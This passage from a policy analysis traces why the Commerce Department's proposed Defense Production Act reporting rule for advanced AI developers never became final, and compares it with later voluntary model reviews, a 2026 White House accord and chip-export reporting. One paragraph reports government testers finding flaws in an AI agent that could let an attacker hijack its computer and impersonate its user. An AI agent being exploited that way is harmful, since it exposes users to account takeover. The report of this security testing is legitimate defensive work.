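The trade associations wrote surprisingly little about legal authority in their October 2024 comments, given the campaign against the order that January. SIIA accepted that the order and the DPA had given BIS its role, and called the agency's experience with export controls an important reason for the choice. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce criticized the burden of the reports but did not challenge BIS's power to require them. The associations may have been saving the legal argument for a lawsuit against a final rule, or they may have expected Trump to win the election and repeal the order, as he had promised.

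SIIA asked BIS to collect only records "narrowly tailored" to national defense. Tying each question more closely to a defense need would also have made the rule harder to challenge in court, a benefit SIIA did not mention. BIS could have followed this advice and still asked about weapons, cyberattacks and the security of model weights.

The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to authorize the reporting explicitly. A law that specified how often companies should file reports, and that the reports should cover safety, could have removed most of the doubts about BIS's authority. It could also have included heavier penalties and avoided the DPA's expiry date.

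### Penalties and expiry

The maximum fine for willfully refusing to answer is $10,000, low enough that a developer convinced the rule was unlawful might have risked it. Its executives could have faced up to a year in prison, so they would have had more reason to obey, or to challenge the rule in court before refusing. A bill before Congress would raise the maximum fine to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

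Most of the DPA is temporary. When BIS published its proposal, the act was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress let that date pass without renewing it. In November 2025 Congress extended the act to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defense bill then extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A temporary spending measure that became law in early September moved the date to 11 December 2026 and made no other change to the act (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026; GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*).

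Section 705, unlike a few provisions of the DPA, expires unless Congress renews it. If BIS's rule had been in force, a notification would have been due on 15 October 2025, during the lapse, and a company could have argued that it did not have to file. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, but the Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, including one from October 1990 to August 1991. A lapse is more likely to disrupt a quarterly duty than a one-off survey, which BIS can postpone.

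The pending bill would extend the act to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill as of 13 August. The House bill would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defense and create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect defense. The Congressional Research Service's overview of the bill mentions no reporting duty for AI developers.

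## Why no final rule followed

BIS did not issue a final rule in the 101 days between the comment deadline and the end of the Biden administration. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the proposal. His administration kept the legal power to require the reports, but it has preferred voluntary arrangements with the companies for AI development in the United States.

### From the comment deadline to the revocation

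Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and Trump won the presidential election on 5 November. The Republican Party's July platform had promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". BIS officials now had good reason to expect that the order, Executive Order 14110, would not last long after Trump took office on 20 January.

The rule still appeared in the government's December Unified Agenda, a regular list of the rules that federal agencies are working on. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) shows the reporting requirements at the "final rule stage", meaning that BIS planned to issue a final rule next. The list also included what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended license requirements for advanced AI chips to exports anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies.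 BIS had sent the Diffusion Rule to other agencies for review in early December, and published it on 15 January 2025. The article mentions no such review of the reporting rule.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, his first day back in office. The same day, he told agencies not to propose or issue any rule until one of his appointees had reviewed and approved it. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which required his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. In a fact sheet, the White House criticized Biden for placing unnecessarily burdensome requirements on AI companies. Section 4.2 was one of the few parts of Biden's order that directly required anything of those companies, so the reporting rule was an obvious candidate to be dropped.

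A proposed rule has no legal force, however, so BIS had nothing to rescind. It could comply with the new policy by doing no more work on the proposal.

### The formal status of the proposal

The "spring" 2025 agenda, published in September, more than seven months after the revocation, still listed the reporting requirements at the final rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The same agenda had an entry titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", so BIS had updated its plans for one of Biden's AI rules but not the entry for the other. The reporting rule may have stayed on the agenda only because nobody removed it, so its listing is poor evidence that BIS still intended to finish it.

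The next agenda appeared in early July 2026 and was apparently the only one planned for the year, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). A law firm's summary of the Commerce Department's entries, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, doesn't mention the reporting rule, even in its list of withdrawn rules, which includes proposed export controls on brain-computer interfaces. But the firm selects rules that affect international trade, and its summary of the previous agenda, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, also left out the reporting rule, which was on that agenda. The omission in 2026 therefore doesn't show whether BIS had withdrawn the rule.

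Before an agency publishes a significant rule, it normally sends a draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) lists the drafts awaiting a decision on 21 May 2026, and the reporting rule is not among them. The rule was therefore not under review on that date, though a review could have ended earlier. It is unclear whether BIS ever completed a draft of the final rule. The agency appears to have left the proposal unfinished without formally withdrawing it.

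It is also unclear whether BIS repeated its January 2024 survey. BIS did not need a final rule to do so. It sends its surveys directly to companies and keeps the answers confidential, so a second one could have attracted little attention.

### What the revocation removed

Commerce already had its Defense Production Act (DPA) powers when President Biden directed it to use them. President Obama had delegated them in Executive Order 13603 of 2012. The proposal's text in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) cites the DPA and Obama's order separately from Biden's order.

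When Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, Commerce was no longer instructed to require the reports, but it kept the authority Obama had delegated to it. BIS could have deleted the reference to the revoked order, relied on the other authorities and continued with the rule. The draft regulation contained its own thresholds and definitions, so it did not need the order to supply them.

BIS's legal position would have been somewhat weaker, because it could no longer have told a court that the President considered the reports necessary and would have had to defend them entirely on its own reasoning about defense supply. If it had waited long, it would probably also have needed to ask for new comments, because the industry was changing so quickly. These are problems for an agency that wants to issue a rule, so they do not explain why BIS stopped.

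### Whether BIS ran out of time

Biden's order had given Commerce 90 days to start requiring information. BIS sent its survey two days before that deadline, then took another seven and a half months to publish the proposal. Comments closed almost a year after the order, and BIS still had to respond to them, revise the regulation and get it through review.

Another BIS rule shows that the agency could move from a proposal to a final rule within four months. On 26 September 2024, two weeks after the AI proposal, BIS proposed to ban the import and sale of certain connected vehicles, meaning cars with communications or automated driving technology linked to China or Russia. The December agenda still listed that rule at the proposed rule stage, an earlier stage than the AI reporting rule. BIS published the final vehicle rule on 16 January 2025, 80 days after comments closed on 28 October.

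BIS could probably have finished the AI reporting rule too if it had given it the same priority as the connected vehicle rule, which was longer and affected a much larger industry. The comparison is not entirely fair, because BIS had already asked for preliminary comments on connected vehicles in March 2024 and knew most of the objections.

BIS may have chosen its priorities with the next administration in mind. Trump was likely to keep a rule against Chinese technology in American cars, but he had promised to repeal the order on which the AI rule was based. An agency with limited staff and eleven weeks left would sensibly work on the rules most likely to last. There is no direct evidence that BIS reasoned this way, but it would explain why BIS did not finish the AI rule, even though it was further along on the agenda than the car rule.

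A shortage of time cannot explain why BIS issued no final rule after January 2025. It has had almost two years since then to complete the rule under its remaining authority.

### Whether an earlier rule would have survived

The Diffusion Rule gives some indication of what would have happened if BIS had finished the reporting rule sooner. It controlled exports of chips and of the weights of the most advanced closed models, for which it used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the reporting proposal. BIS published it five days before Trump took office, and companies were to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025.

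On 13 May, two days before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's mid-year review, found that the rule had not yet been formally removed and was not being enforced. BIS removed it on 19 November 2026 through an interim final rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Diffusion Rule had existed for 22 months with almost no effect, and the agency confirmed in the interim final rule that it had never enforced it.

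The reporting rule would have been even easier to neutralize. If BIS had published it on 15 January 2025 with the usual 30 days before it took effect, the new administration could have postponed it by 60 days from 20 January, as Trump had asked agencies to consider for recent rules. It would then have taken effect on 21 March, and the first notifications would have been due on 15 April. Companies would have sent these notifications by email, and BIS would have received the substantive information only if it asked for it. Officials who disliked the rule could therefore have left the emails unanswered.

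If BIS had issued a final rule in January 2025, Congress could have overturned it, which could have left BIS with less power to require reports than it has now. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can overturn rules from the last months of the previous one by a simple majority in each house, with the President's signature. In 2025 this covered rules issued since about mid-August 2024, before BIS published its proposal. Once Congress overturns a rule, the agency may not issue one that is substantially the same unless a new law authorizes it.

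The Diffusion Rule had far more powerful opponents than the reporting rule, including Nvidia and foreign governments whose countries faced limits on chip imports. The reporting rule, a questionnaire for at most 15 American companies, might have provoked less lobbying. But the Diffusion Rule was based on export control law and did not depend on Biden's AI order, so the review that Trump ordered on 23 January targeted the reporting rule more directly.

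The vehicle rule, which BIS published one day after the Diffusion Rule, survived. It fitted the new administration's policy toward China, so a rule's content seems to have mattered more than its timing. The reporting rule also had a national security purpose, but BIS aimed it at American companies, and Trump had campaigned against regulating them.

One good argument for finishing the rule anyway is that, even unenforced, it might still have been available in 2026, when the White House became more interested in examining advanced models. BIS could then have started sending questions without a new rulemaking. It probably would not have done so, though, because that year the administration set up a voluntary review of new models and removed the Diffusion Rule instead of reviving it.

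### Industry opposition and legal doubts

The published industry comments offer little evidence that companies stopped the rule. The trade associations asked BIS to change the proposal, not withdraw it. BIS could have made most of those changes in a final rule, and a schedule of two reports a year would have largely satisfied CCIA and SIIA.

Opposition outside the docket was harsher. Technology lobbyists attacked the use of the DPA in January 2024. In July the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump and named AI policy among their reasons. Such opponents may have helped put the promise of repeal into the platform, but nothing suggests they cared about the details of section 702.7. If industry opposition mattered, it did so mainly by influencing Trump's policy, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the change of administration.

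Later events do show that investors and companies could influence that policy. In May 2026 Trump postponed signing an order on reviews of advanced models. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model, and the version he signed in June gives it 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) attributes the delay to pushback from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. Such a review could hold up a product launch, so companies have a much stronger reason to object to it than to a quarterly questionnaire.

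Doubts about legal authority explain even less of why no final rule followed. BIS published its proposal after the Supreme Court had made agencies' interpretations of the law harder to defend, so it had evidently decided to accept the legal risk. In Executive Order 14179, Trump objected to the policy rather than its legal basis, and his administration has interpreted the DPA broadly. Legal doubts might have become decisive if BIS had issued a final rule and a company had sued.

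The change of administration best explains why no final rule followed. BIS started slowly, but this mattered only because the presidency changed hands before the rule was ready. Otherwise, BIS could have taken until mid-2025 to finish, and the December agenda suggests it would have.

### Voluntary testing

The federal government still seeks information about advanced AI models, partly through voluntary agreements under which developers let the Commerce Department test them. The department's AI Safety Institute tested OpenAI and Anthropic models under such agreements before the end of 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept the agreements.

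Testing can give the government information that the proposed rule would have missed. In September 2025, OpenAI said the Center's staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI could not have reported the flaws to BIS before the staff found them, because it did not know about them. It fixed them within one business day.

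Trump expanded this approach with an executive order on 2 June 2026. It allows the government to review the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their public release, if the developer agrees, according to Newsday (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA must also set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software vulnerabilities, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. This clearinghouse resembles the one IAPS had wanted BIS to become, but covers only cybersecurity.

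Trump's order and Biden's both aimed to show the government powerful models before the public could use them, and PPC Land called their logic structurally identical for that reason. Their timing, however, is very different. If a developer decided in April on a training run from August to November and planned to release the model the following February, BIS would have heard about the run under Biden's order in April or, at the latest, July. The month-long review under Trump's order would begin in January, after the training had finished and when a thief could already have stolen the weights.

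A review before public release may also miss models that a company uses only internally. The proposed rule would have covered large training runs regardless of how the developer planned to use the model. It would also have covered large computing clusters, which model testing does not reveal.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the new reviews cover. In July 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed as open questions how the process would work, which models counted as frontier models and whether participation was truly voluntary. The framework was still secret on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. BIS would have kept the companies' answers confidential too, but anyone could read its proposed thresholds and deadlines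 and object to them.

It is reasonable to doubt that companies can really refuse. In mid-2026 an export directive from BIS led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Commerce reversed the directive some weeks later, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026). A developer that knows BIS can do this may hesitate to turn down a voluntary review. Some companies might have found the proposed rule less threatening, since it would have required only disclosure.

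### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. They made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

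On 3 December the White House added dates, announcing that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves". That is a little harsh, given the role of outside auditors. An auditor with access to a company's records could check, for example, whether the company had reported all its tests for dangerous capabilities. The proposed rule had no equivalent, so BIS would have had to take such claims largely on trust.

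But an audit informs the government only if someone passes on the findings. An auditor might tell a company's board that its model weights were badly protected, and the board might fix the problem without telling any official. BIS would have asked the company about those protections directly. The standards due in January could require auditors to send serious findings to the government.

The accord also covers fewer companies. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, although both run very large datacenters and would almost certainly have had to report clusters to BIS. An audit of one company's safety controls also does not show how much computing power the country has, which was one of the main things BIS wanted to know.

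The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). To do this without Congress, it would need an existing statute, and the DPA would be an obvious candidate. The administration would then face much the same legal questions as BIS did in 2024. It would also face a further difficulty, because the DPA more clearly authorizes collecting information than dictating how a company supervises its own work.

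### Mandatory reports on exported chips

BIS still imposes some reporting requirements. Under the interim final rule of 19 November 2026, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips for companies headquartered in the US are exempt if certain reporting requirements are met. The rule also requires chip exporters and overseas datacenters to investigate who their customers are.

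BIS thus accepts that it needs regular reports on who holds large amounts of computing power, at least where Chinese companies might gain access to it. An American company depends on such reports to install advanced chips in Malaysia without a license, but the November rule requires no report to BIS for the same cluster in Texas.
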